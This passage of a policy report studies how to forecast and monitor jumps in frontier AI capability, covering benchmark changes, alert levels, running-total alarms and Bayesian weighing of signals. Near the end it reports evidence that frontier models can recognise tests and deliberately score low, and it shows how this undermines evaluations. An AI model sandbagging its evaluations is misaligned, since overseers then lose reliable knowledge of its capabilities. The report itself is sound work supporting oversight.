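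A second response is that some jumps still appear when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of exam questions to test copies of models saved during training. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only after the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The 2025 work on phase transitions also found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, though only in small models.

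Scoring rules therefore explain many of the reported jumps but probably not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests checking whether a claimed jump survives a different measure, a different subset of the questions and a different prompt, and whether anything inside the model changed to produce it. Outsiders can run the first three checks on a released model if they can afford the tests. The last check usually requires access to the model's internal workings.

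### Can anyone predict performance on a task?

Researchers have tried to predict how a large model will do on a task from the pre-training losses of smaller ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that a simple linear relationship fitted closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

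Developers may be able to predict capabilities better than outsiders can. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that pre-training loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes. Developers know their own losses and data, which outsiders usually don't. But developers may change the data from one model to the next, and the finding doesn't cover what reinforcement learning adds after pre-training.

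Another approach does not assume that performance follows a particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on the records of open models, that predicts a model's later accuracy. It uses the model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data.

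An average error that small would be excellent for most purposes, but it could hide the event a monitor worries about. Errors of one point on 65 tasks and 66 points on one other would produce almost the same average.

How well a model performs a task can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which determines, among other things, the values with which a model starts training. On some tasks, the results fell into two groups, one high and one low. On an addition task, the groups remained when pass-or-fail scoring was replaced with a continuous measure, the model's worst loss on any single token of the answer.

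*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces these differences to events during training. The experiments used five sizes of the open model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned the attention patterns a task needs, which determine the earlier parts of the text it draws on. The timing was partly random.

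Suppose two of ten small models learn a skill, and eight of ten larger ones do. The average success rate rises smoothly from 20% to 80%, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. A company that trains one large model gets only one draw from that distribution, so even its own staff could be surprised by whether the model has the skill. These models are tiny by frontier standards, though, and repeating a frontier run ten times to check for the same pattern would be extremely expensive.

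### A real step in late 2024

The best example of a real jump in capability across many tasks is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best on three of the measures, which were the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

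The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might miss a change in the trend. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so the change may have been smaller in other areas.

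Epoch AI's later trend data suggest a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, with the two ECI lines 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024. The first result was ambiguous because o1-mini scored 136.6, within the 90% range for the next model on the old line. The full o1, released in December, scored 142.7, which was 3.5 points above that range. Epoch AI drew the range with hindsight, so an analyst at the time would have found it even harder to tell whether capabilities had jumped.

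### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.50% to 62.7%

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, designed the games for players who receive no instructions. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and must discover the rules and goals. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the number people need.

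The table gives five results on the standard harness. The odds are the score divided by the remainder.

| 2026 | Model | Score | Odds compared with the row above | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | | 155.0 |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 times | 157.7 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 5.6 times | 161.1 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 5.1 times | 161.6 |
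| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 3.9 times | 167 |

Astra's ECI score comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 entry on the model. It is 1.7 points above the trend for that date and well within the 90% range.

On the odds scale, each model improved on the one before by a factor of three to six, so no row stands out. In percentage points, the first gain is one and the last is more than 30. The scoring probably widens this difference. ARC Prize expected AI to need far more actions than people, but it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. A model that gets stuck early also never reaches the later levels, so a modest improvement in working out the rules can raise the score a lot.

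The test conditions also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default prompt that invited models to carry information forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models with it, to save about $40,000. The Opus 4.8 run exceeded the $10,000 testing limit then in place, whereas Astra's best standard run cost $26,098. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its High effort setting, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra scored 54.8% at its own High setting and from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort settings.

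The harness had the largest measured effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model.

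OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support it. A second harness, which lets a model use its developer's memory features, raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same day. Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Many reports then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made the same mistake.

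The harness can't explain the whole rise from Sol to Astra, because the gain is still 55 points on the standard harness. With the developer's memory features, the gain is about 60 points, from 38.3% to between 96.7% and 99.9%, though the 38.3% comes from public games and the higher scores from private ones.

It may explain much of the difference between Sol and Opus 5. The two models came out 15 days apart and are half a point apart on the ECI, yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as much on the standard harness. Either ARC-AGI-3 measures something that the ECI doesn't, or the harness lowered Sol's score more than Opus 5's. Strands Agents, which develops agent software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. If an independent test on the private games confirmed that, a model from July could already do what Astra did in September.

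The best ECI score rose by 8.4 points between early March and early September, compared with the 7.1 points expected from the trend. That is faster than expected, but hardly a step change. ARC Prize did call Astra "a noticeable step-function change", and Astra does play well, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### FrontierMath: a test that changed between readings

Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems, each worth one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

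Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, changed it several times between those results. It raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, because models were increasingly running out of tokens, and corrected two problems in January 2026, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May 2026, a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers.

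The new version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and seven removed problems out of Tier 4's original 50. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relaying Epoch AI's announcement, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

The changes to the problem set explain at most 32 of the 79 points between Astra and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved nine of the 48 private problems in the old version, or 19%. Even if it failed all seven of the problems that Epoch AI later removed, and would have solved all 12 of the corrected ones, its score on the new version would be 21 out of 41, or 51%.

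Steady general progress could explain much of the rest. Where one of Epoch AI's logistic curves is steep, a small gain on the ECI brings a large gain on the benchmark. Astra is 14 ECI points above Gemini 3 Pro. A curve that rose almost ten percentage points per ECI point near its middle would take a model's score from 19% to 98% over that distance.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so an OpenAI record on the benchmark needs more scrutiny than one set by a company without that access.

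### Cyber tasks: two models above the trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

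AISI gave every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so a higher token limit can't explain the result. A delayed release can't explain it either, because a delay would have put the models on or below the trend. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, however. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could not show how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

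AISI also runs two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. If the steps were equally hard and independent, those results would imply success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step, while a model with a 90% rate would finish only 3% of the time. A small gain in reliability per step could therefore take a model from almost never finishing to finishing often. AISI also publishes the average number of steps each model completes, which is a better basis for forecasting than the first complete success.

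The newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received after publishing results for an earlier one, also completed the other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. Someone tracking only the names of released models would have had no reason to expect a change. The ranges have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with network access, so these results don't establish that either model could break into a well-protected company.

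### How often broad measures agree

| Apparent jump | Broad measures | Did they jump too? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, late 2024 | a step on three measures out of four | yes |
| ARC-AGI-3, March to September 2026 | best ECI score up 8.4 points, against 7.1 on trend | no |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, November 2025 to September 2026 | best ECI score up 13.9 points, against 11.2 on trend | no |
| AISI's cyber tasks, spring 2026 | METR's doubling time falls from 4.2 to 4.0 months when AISI includes Mythos Preview | barely |

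Broad measures clearly showed a matching jump in one of the four cases. These cases were chosen because they looked dramatic, so one in four is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The ECI data do suggest that broad jumps are rare. Since September 2024, 13 reasoning models have set a new ECI record in Epoch AI's data, which end just before Astra, and none was much more than two points, or about seven weeks of progress, from the trend line. Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, so their closeness to it is weaker evidence than it looks.

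Astra's result was similar on another broad index, which combines a different set of tests and gave it the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 have little room left to measure improvement beyond Astra, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a five-point gain in November for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

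A mismatch between the ECI and a single skill should worry people most when the skill is cyber capability. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the ECI, slightly below the trend for its release date, but far exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks. The index may therefore have missed a sharp gain in this skill. Because AISI kept its tasks and token limit constant, its result is better evidence of a real, if narrow, jump than the larger rise on ARC-AGI-3.

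## How jumps weaken trend-based monitoring

A jump does less harm if testers issue a warning while models are still well below the dangerous level of capability. The margin they need depends on how often they test, how fast models improve between tests, and how large a jump they want to allow for.

### How early the alert has to come

Suppose a government considers a 50% time horizon of 40 hours dangerous and tests the leading models every six months. A model just below 40 hours today could be far above it by the next test, so the government has to act at a lower reading, the alert level. If ability doubles every *d* months and the tests are *t* months apart, then:

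growth between tests = 2^(*t*/*d*)

Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. With *d* = 4 and *t* = 6, ability grows by a factor of 2.8 between tests, so the alert level is 40/2.8, or about 14 hours. A model that scores just under 14 hours will reach 40 hours at about the time of the next test.

This allows for steady growth but not for a jump. If a single release can also double the value that the trend predicts, the government has to halve the alert level to about 7 hours:

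alert level = danger line / (size of jump × growth between tests)

| Months between tests | Growth between tests | Alert level, no jump | Alert level, one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 34 hours | 17 hours |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 12 | 8 times | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |

More frequent tests reduce the growth between them, but they can't reduce the jump, because one release can bring all of it at once.

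An alert threshold of 14 hours is close to the 16-hour ceiling of the tasks METR used until November 2026, and readings a little below that ceiling were also uncertain. A model with a true horizon of 14 hours could easily test at ten hours. If it did, the government would wait another six months.

An alert level of seven hours is easier to measure than one of 14 hours and would have given more warning. Claude Opus 4.6 passed seven hours in February 2026, while the 14-hour alert would not have gone off until Claude Mythos Preview in May. If the trend continued, the best models reached 40 hours in about September, so the lower alert would have given about seven months' notice and the higher one about four. But when no jump comes, the lower alert goes off one doubling too early, adding four months of investigation or restrictions.

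The calculation also assumes that testers see the newest model and that the government acts at once. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that automated comparisons with older models take days and that closer tests of a dangerous skill can take a couple of weeks. A developer may also keep a model to itself for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If the government then needs three months to respond, the six-month interval lengthens to 13 months, in which growth is 9.5-fold. The alert level then falls to about four hours, before any allowance for a jump. GPT-5 had nearly reached that level in August 2025.

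A safe margin can become too small if progress speeds up. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, ability grows eightfold in six months, and the alert should drop from 14 hours to five. A government that kept it at 14 hours could see a model just below that level at one test and above 110 hours at the next.

### When developers test

Developers start a new assessment when they have added a certain amount of computing, when a certain time has passed, or when an early-warning test gives a high result. Many combine these rules, as the policy extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show.

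Under its policy before February 2026, Anthropic ran a full assessment if a model had gained fourfold in effective compute since its last assessment, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts efficiency gains as if they were extra computing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates a normal year's progress as three times the computing and three times the efficiency, or nine times the effective compute. At that pace a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

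Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. If performance means time horizon and the doubling time is four months, a sixfold increase takes more than ten months. The sixfold rule would trigger an early test only if a jump multiplied performance by at least 3.6 on top of three months' normal growth.

Microsoft runs an early-warning test during and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months. Magic, which develops AI for programming, planned to bring in a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities if its models scored above 50% on a coding benchmark. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely more on events, such as a planned release or an unexpectedly large gain in an updated model.

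Several of these rules use a six-month period, and Anthropic now publishes its risk reports at most six months apart, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In six months, ability grows by a factor of 1.9 at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, but by a factor of 2.8 at the recent pace. A developer that has kept the same interval therefore needs a wider margin than before.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test earlier and more thoroughly when they expect a large jump in capability, but it sets no fixed interval for testing. It says developers who raise capability in small, planned steps usually face fewer surprises. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists the timing and frequency of assessments as a possible subject for a future paper.

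Developers have been vaguer about margins than about intervals. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. An outsider can't tell whether that meant a factor of 1.5 or 5. The current version says Anthropic cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Without that detail, it is hard to set a numerical margin.

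### When gains come from reinforcement learning or a better harness

The three kinds of rule work differently when a model improves without a large new pre-training run:

| Rule | Gain from reinforcement learning | Gain from a better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | may not trigger a test | doesn't trigger a test |
| Elapsed time | testers find it at the next scheduled test | testers find it then, if they use the new harness |
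| Early-warning test | triggers a full assessment if the test covers the skill | triggers one only if testers rerun the test with the new harness |

If a developer uses 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, total compute rises by only 20%, far short of a fourfold increase, however much the model improves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, best used as a first filter to pick out models that may need a closer look.

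Anthropic's old rule was less crude than that example because it expressed a model's results on automated tests as effective compute, so a gain from reinforcement learning could in principle count. But Anthropic said it had no precise way to measure the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements, so it added the six-month limit.

A better harness can raise a model's score without further training. When OpenAI changed two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games almost tripled. A government that had tested the model a month earlier would have had an outdated result, and no new model would have prompted it to test again. OpenAI's safety framework accordingly treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's full ability as a lower bound.

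Some rules allow for this. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, suggests lighter tests when a model gets new tools, new permissions or more computing power to answer questions. But customers and rivals can build better harnesses without telling the developer. Testers would have to rerun their tests on old models whenever a much better harness appeared, and each round would take more work as the number of models still in use grew.

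Early-warning tests can also miss a gain in one dangerous skill. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that a model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below that threshold. This saves work when skills improve together. Unless the benchmarks measured hacking directly, the presumption would be risky for a model like GPT-5.5, which was slightly below the trend on the ECI but far above it on AISI's cyber tasks.

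### Detecting a change of pace

An analyst can also look for signs that the trend itself has changed. One method is to keep a running total of how much faster models have improved than expected:

new total = old total + actual gain − expected gain

If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero so that a slow year doesn't hide a later acceleration. When the total passes a chosen level, the analyst raises an alarm. Factories use similar running totals to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment.

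Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* provides a case to try this on. It estimates that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The table below starts on 9 April 2024 with scores from Epoch AI, expects 8 points a year, and sets the alarm at 5 points:

| Date in 2024 | New record | ECI | Actual gain | Expected gain | Running total |
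|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.61 | | | 0 |
| 13 May | GPT-4o | 128.80 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 20 June | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 12 September | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 | 1.84 | 5.62 |
| 17 December | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 2.10 | 9.55 |

The alarm goes off on 12 September, five months after the estimated change. OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini, with a score of 135.77. If it had released only o1-preview, the total would have been 4.7 and the alarm would not have gone off until December.

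A lower alarm level normally gives an earlier warning. If progress had accelerated smoothly from 8 to 15 points a year, the total would have grown by 7 points a year, reaching 2 points after about three and a half months and 5 points after about eight and a half. But the actual increase came almost entirely from one release, so lowering the alarm level from 5 points to 1 would not have triggered the alarm any earlier.

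Lower alarm levels also produce more false alarms. Epoch AI gives GPT-3.5, from March 2022, a score of 118.6, 8.7 points above the record set that January. The expected gain over those weeks was 1 point, so the running total would have risen by more than 7 points, enough to trigger an alarm set at 5 points. But progress did not speed up afterwards. GPT-4 set the next record a year later with a gain of 7.2 points, slightly less than expected. An alarm level of 8 points would have avoided this false alarm if the total had started from zero, but it would also have delayed the 2024 alarm to 17 December. This example is only a rough guide because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

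Nobody could have run this exercise in 2024, because Epoch AI compiled the index later. The scores in the table come from September 2026 data, and Epoch AI estimated the expected rate of 8 points from results up to December 2025.

The five-month delay is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the delay could be from under a month to 18 months. If the acceleration began with reasoning models, as Epoch AI's later work suggests, there was no delay, because the alarm went off on the day OpenAI released the first such model.

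Anthropic uses a stricter test for one kind of acceleration. Its policy treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if overall capabilities improve, or look set to improve, at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The company compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. This rule makes a single strong release less likely to cause a false alarm, but estimating a new rate takes time. METR's estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that even about a year of data would not be enough to tell whether the rate of progress had doubled.

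### Tests that reach their ceiling

A benchmark can't reveal a large jump in capability if scores are already near the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so no later model can beat it by more than 2.4 points. Someone keeping a running total of gains above the expected trend would go on expecting gains that could not occur. The total would fall to zero and progress would appear to slow, even if models were improving faster than before.

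The usual remedy is to add harder tests before scores on the old ones reach the maximum. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the institute had begun tracking 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the ECI. The Frontier Model Forum also describes tasks with graduated difficulty and partial credit.

Hard tests are expensive to build, especially if they measure long tasks. Even if every attempt succeeded, timing three people on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would require 2,400 hours of skilled labour, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

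New tests also make results hard to compare over time. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose by the equivalent of two and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time. An alarm based on both sets of results would have wrongly counted this as an improvement in the models. Testers can prevent this error by running the old models on the new tests, but that costs money too, and ARC Prize skipped it for that reason when it changed its default prompt.

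### Trends that rest on few models

Epoch AI estimated the 2024 acceleration from only 17 record-setting models. Its 90% interval for the earlier rate runs from 6 to 11 points a year, and progress afterwards could have been 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast. The rate chosen from that interval can determine whether an alarm goes off. At 6 points a year, the running total in September 2024 would have been 6.5. At 11 points a year, it would have been 4.3, and no alarm would have gone off until December.

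Epoch AI also checked whether its data required two rates rather than one. It drew 2,000 new samples from the records and compared a straight line with a line that bends once. The bent line did better in 90% of the samples by one standard statistical measure and in about 80% by another. This is reasonable evidence of a change, but a government might want more before it restricts an industry.

Waiting for more records would make the trend more reliable but shorten the lead time. In Epoch AI's data, reasoning models set a new record about every seven and a half weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Waiting for five more records would take almost nine months, and at the usual rate the best score would rise by about 10 points in that time.

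An analyst could instead use more existing models, including those that set no record. Epoch AI tried this in its April 2026 report by following the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its broad conclusions held. However, a model designed to be cheap may be weak evidence of what the company's best model can do.

Developers' release habits can also distort a trend. If a company starts releasing models more often, progress can appear faster even if its research has not sped up. Epoch AI corrected for this by drawing straight lines between successive records and taking a value from them for each day. The correction works well for past data, but an analyst can't draw the latest line until the next record arrives, so an alarm that relied on it would always be one release late.

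### Forecast intervals that assume smooth growth

Epoch AI's trend predicts a best ECI score of 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The upper end is 6.2 points above the trend, or about five months of progress, so a model could be almost that far ahead of schedule and still fall within the interval.

The interval may still be too narrow because it doesn't allow for a new jump. Epoch AI calculates it by refitting a straight line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. Both steps assume the next model will follow the same trend as the previous ones, which o1 did not do in December 2024.

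The data contain one clear jump across broad measures in about three and a half years, or one in seven half-year periods. If that rate continues and every jump takes the best score outside the forecast interval, a 90% interval would contain the best score only about 77% of the time (0.9 × 6/7). One past jump is very little evidence for the rate, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Forecasters can allow for jumps by publishing two forecasts, one for steady growth and one that adds a jump of a stated size, with a rough probability for the jump. The alert levels of 14 and 7 hours are an example of such a pair. Two forecasts are more useful than one with very wide intervals, which gives officials little help in deciding when to act. Officials still have to decide how much to spend preparing for a jump that may not happen.

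## Combining signals and deciding when to act

No outside indicator of AI progress is reliable enough to justify a severe response on its own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a dashboard of indicators, but an official who sees three rising and two flat still has to judge what they mean together. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, combines such mixed signals into a single probability.

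### Adding up the evidence

The CIA tested the rule for warnings of war, as described by Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how likely the evidence is if the event is coming, divided by how likely it is otherwise. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border before a war as at other times, the ratio for a troop movement is 2. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimated probability of the event.

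Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer will have a model with some dangerous capability within six months. An analyst then sees a signal that appears in 70% of cases where the developer reaches the capability in that time and 20% of cases where it doesn't. The signal is 3.5 times as likely in the first group, so the odds rise from 1/9 to 3.5/9, which is a probability of 28%. Likewise, in 1,000 such cases, the signal would appear in 70 of the 100 where the developer reaches the capability and 180 of the 900 where it doesn't, so only 70 of the 250 signals, or 28%, would be correct.

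| Evidence | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| One signal | 28% |
| Two independent signals of the same strength | 58% |
| Two signals copied from the same press report | 28% |
| Two signals that partly overlap | 36% |
| The analyst looked for the signal and it wasn't there | 4% |

In the table, once one of the two overlapping signals has appeared, the other is assumed to follow in 85% of true cases and 60% of false ones, so the second signal has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

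The last row is easy to neglect because news reports cover events, not their absence. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how a CIA team accounted for absent events when forecasting wars in the Middle East in the 1970s. When necessary, the team added an item to its list of evidence and asked how likely it was that only the listed events would occur if each hypothesis were true. The absence of a signal counts as evidence only if the analyst would have noticed the signal had it occurred. The lack of an announcement from a secretive company is therefore hardly any evidence, unlike a missing roof on a clear satellite image.

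The starting probability matters as much as the signals. The same two independent signals that raise a 1% chance to 11% would raise a 30% chance to 84%. Officials who agree about every piece of evidence can therefore still disagree about whether to act.

The method's main advantage may be that it exposes such disagreements. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that in August 1969 six CIA analysts put the chance of a Soviet attack on China in September at anything from 20% to 85%, and accused one another of ignoring crucial facts. When they then had to estimate likelihoods for individual events, they found that one of them considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

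### When several signals are really one

Counting the same evidence twice is probably the easiest mistake to make with this method. In the 1969 exercise, one analyst might list a Soviet diplomatic probe while another listed a contact between American and Soviet officials, when both meant the same meeting. The organisers merged such entries into a single list. An analyst following AI companies can similarly group reports by their original source, since ten articles about a delayed model may all depend on one leak.

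Signals from different developers can overlap too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists things developers share, including training data, cloud providers, test suites and staff who move between companies. If several developers cross a danger threshold in the same period, Mehta would treat this as a warning about the whole industry, which a government body receiving all their reports could spot before any one company did. That seems right, provided somebody first checks that the tester hasn't just introduced a better test harness.

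Evidence also goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. As Zlotnick points out, governments change their minds, so even an honest assurance loses value over time. Companies' statements can go out of date within weeks, as OpenAI's August account of its pauses on Astra did. Schweitzer's team recalculated the probabilities using only evidence from a fixed recent period.

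New evidence adds little when it fits competing explanations equally well. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. An analyst who already thinks the threats are a bluff will find the troop movements as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion. Similarly, new chips and greater secrecy fit both an ordinary product launch and a dangerous model. An analyst who expects a launch needs evidence that distinguishes between the two, such as a test of the dangerous skill.

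### Working out why a model is late

The rule can also compare several explanations for a delay. The table covers four possible main causes of a late release. Nobody has measured how often these observations follow these causes, so every number is a judgement, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| | Disappointing results | Safety concerns | Too little computing capacity | Software trouble |
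|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 35% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the developer declares a new safety threshold | 5% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that its new data centre opens on time | 70% | 70% | 15% | 70% |
| Chance that the head of training leaves or is replaced | 40% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a smaller model comes out first | 50% | 40% | 50% | 15% |

A new data centre that opens on time is evidence against a shortage of computing capacity but doesn't help distinguish between the other causes. A smaller model is evidence mainly against software trouble, since it probably uses the same software. The staff change in the table is the departure of the head of training, but the resignation of a senior safety researcher would point towards safety concerns.

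To use the table, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the chances of what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the developer declares a safety threshold and its data centre opens on time, the probability of safety concerns rises from 15% to 68%. If the developer declares no safety threshold, the data centre opens on time, the head of training leaves and a smaller model comes out first, the probability of disappointing results rises from 35% to 79%.

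Changing one disputed estimate can reverse the conclusion. Developers with disappointing results have an incentive to present a weak model as a dangerous one. If this led them to declare a threshold 25% of the time instead of 5%, disappointing results would be slightly more likely than safety concerns, at 49% to 42%, given the same declaration and on-time data centre. Outsiders could therefore rely on OpenAI's August statement that it had preliminary evidence of a Critical cyber capability in Astra only to the extent that they were confident it wouldn't have said so for other reasons.

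The calculation also assumes that a delay has only one cause, although it can have several. Schweitzer's team similarly treated its possible wars as mutually exclusive, while admitting that they might overlap.

### Concealment and gaming

A developer can lawfully hide its progress by choosing which results to announce, renting computing capacity in buildings that another company owns, or keeping a model for internal use. These choices don't necessarily indicate bad intentions, since companies also guard their plans from competitors.

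Evidence is hardest to manipulate when faking it would be expensive or illegal, or when someone other than the developer produces it:

| Source | How hard it is to manipulate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Images of cooling and power equipment | very hard, because a convincing fake would cost almost as much as the real thing | who uses the site, and for what |
| Chip makers' accounts | hard, because another company prepares them and auditors check them | where each chip went |
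| Share prospectuses and permits | hard, because false statements can bring penalties | whatever the law doesn't ask about |
| Independent tests with secret tasks | hard to score too high, easier to score too low | models the tester hasn't seen |
| A developer's own test scores | easy, because it chooses the test, the harness and the date | results it didn't publish |
| Executives' posts and anonymous leaks | very easy, because they cost almost nothing | most of the context |

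The physical evidence that is hardest to fake is also the least direct evidence of what a model can do. Employees know much more about a model's capabilities, which is one reason *The Closing Window* recommends legal protection for whistleblowers alongside compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks.

Low test scores deserve particular caution. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise some tests and deliberately do badly on them. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a model initially has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a low score reduces that chance to about 1%. But if half of the models that the test would have caught hide their ability, a low score reduces it only to about 6%. A high score on secret tasks is much more reliable, because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks.

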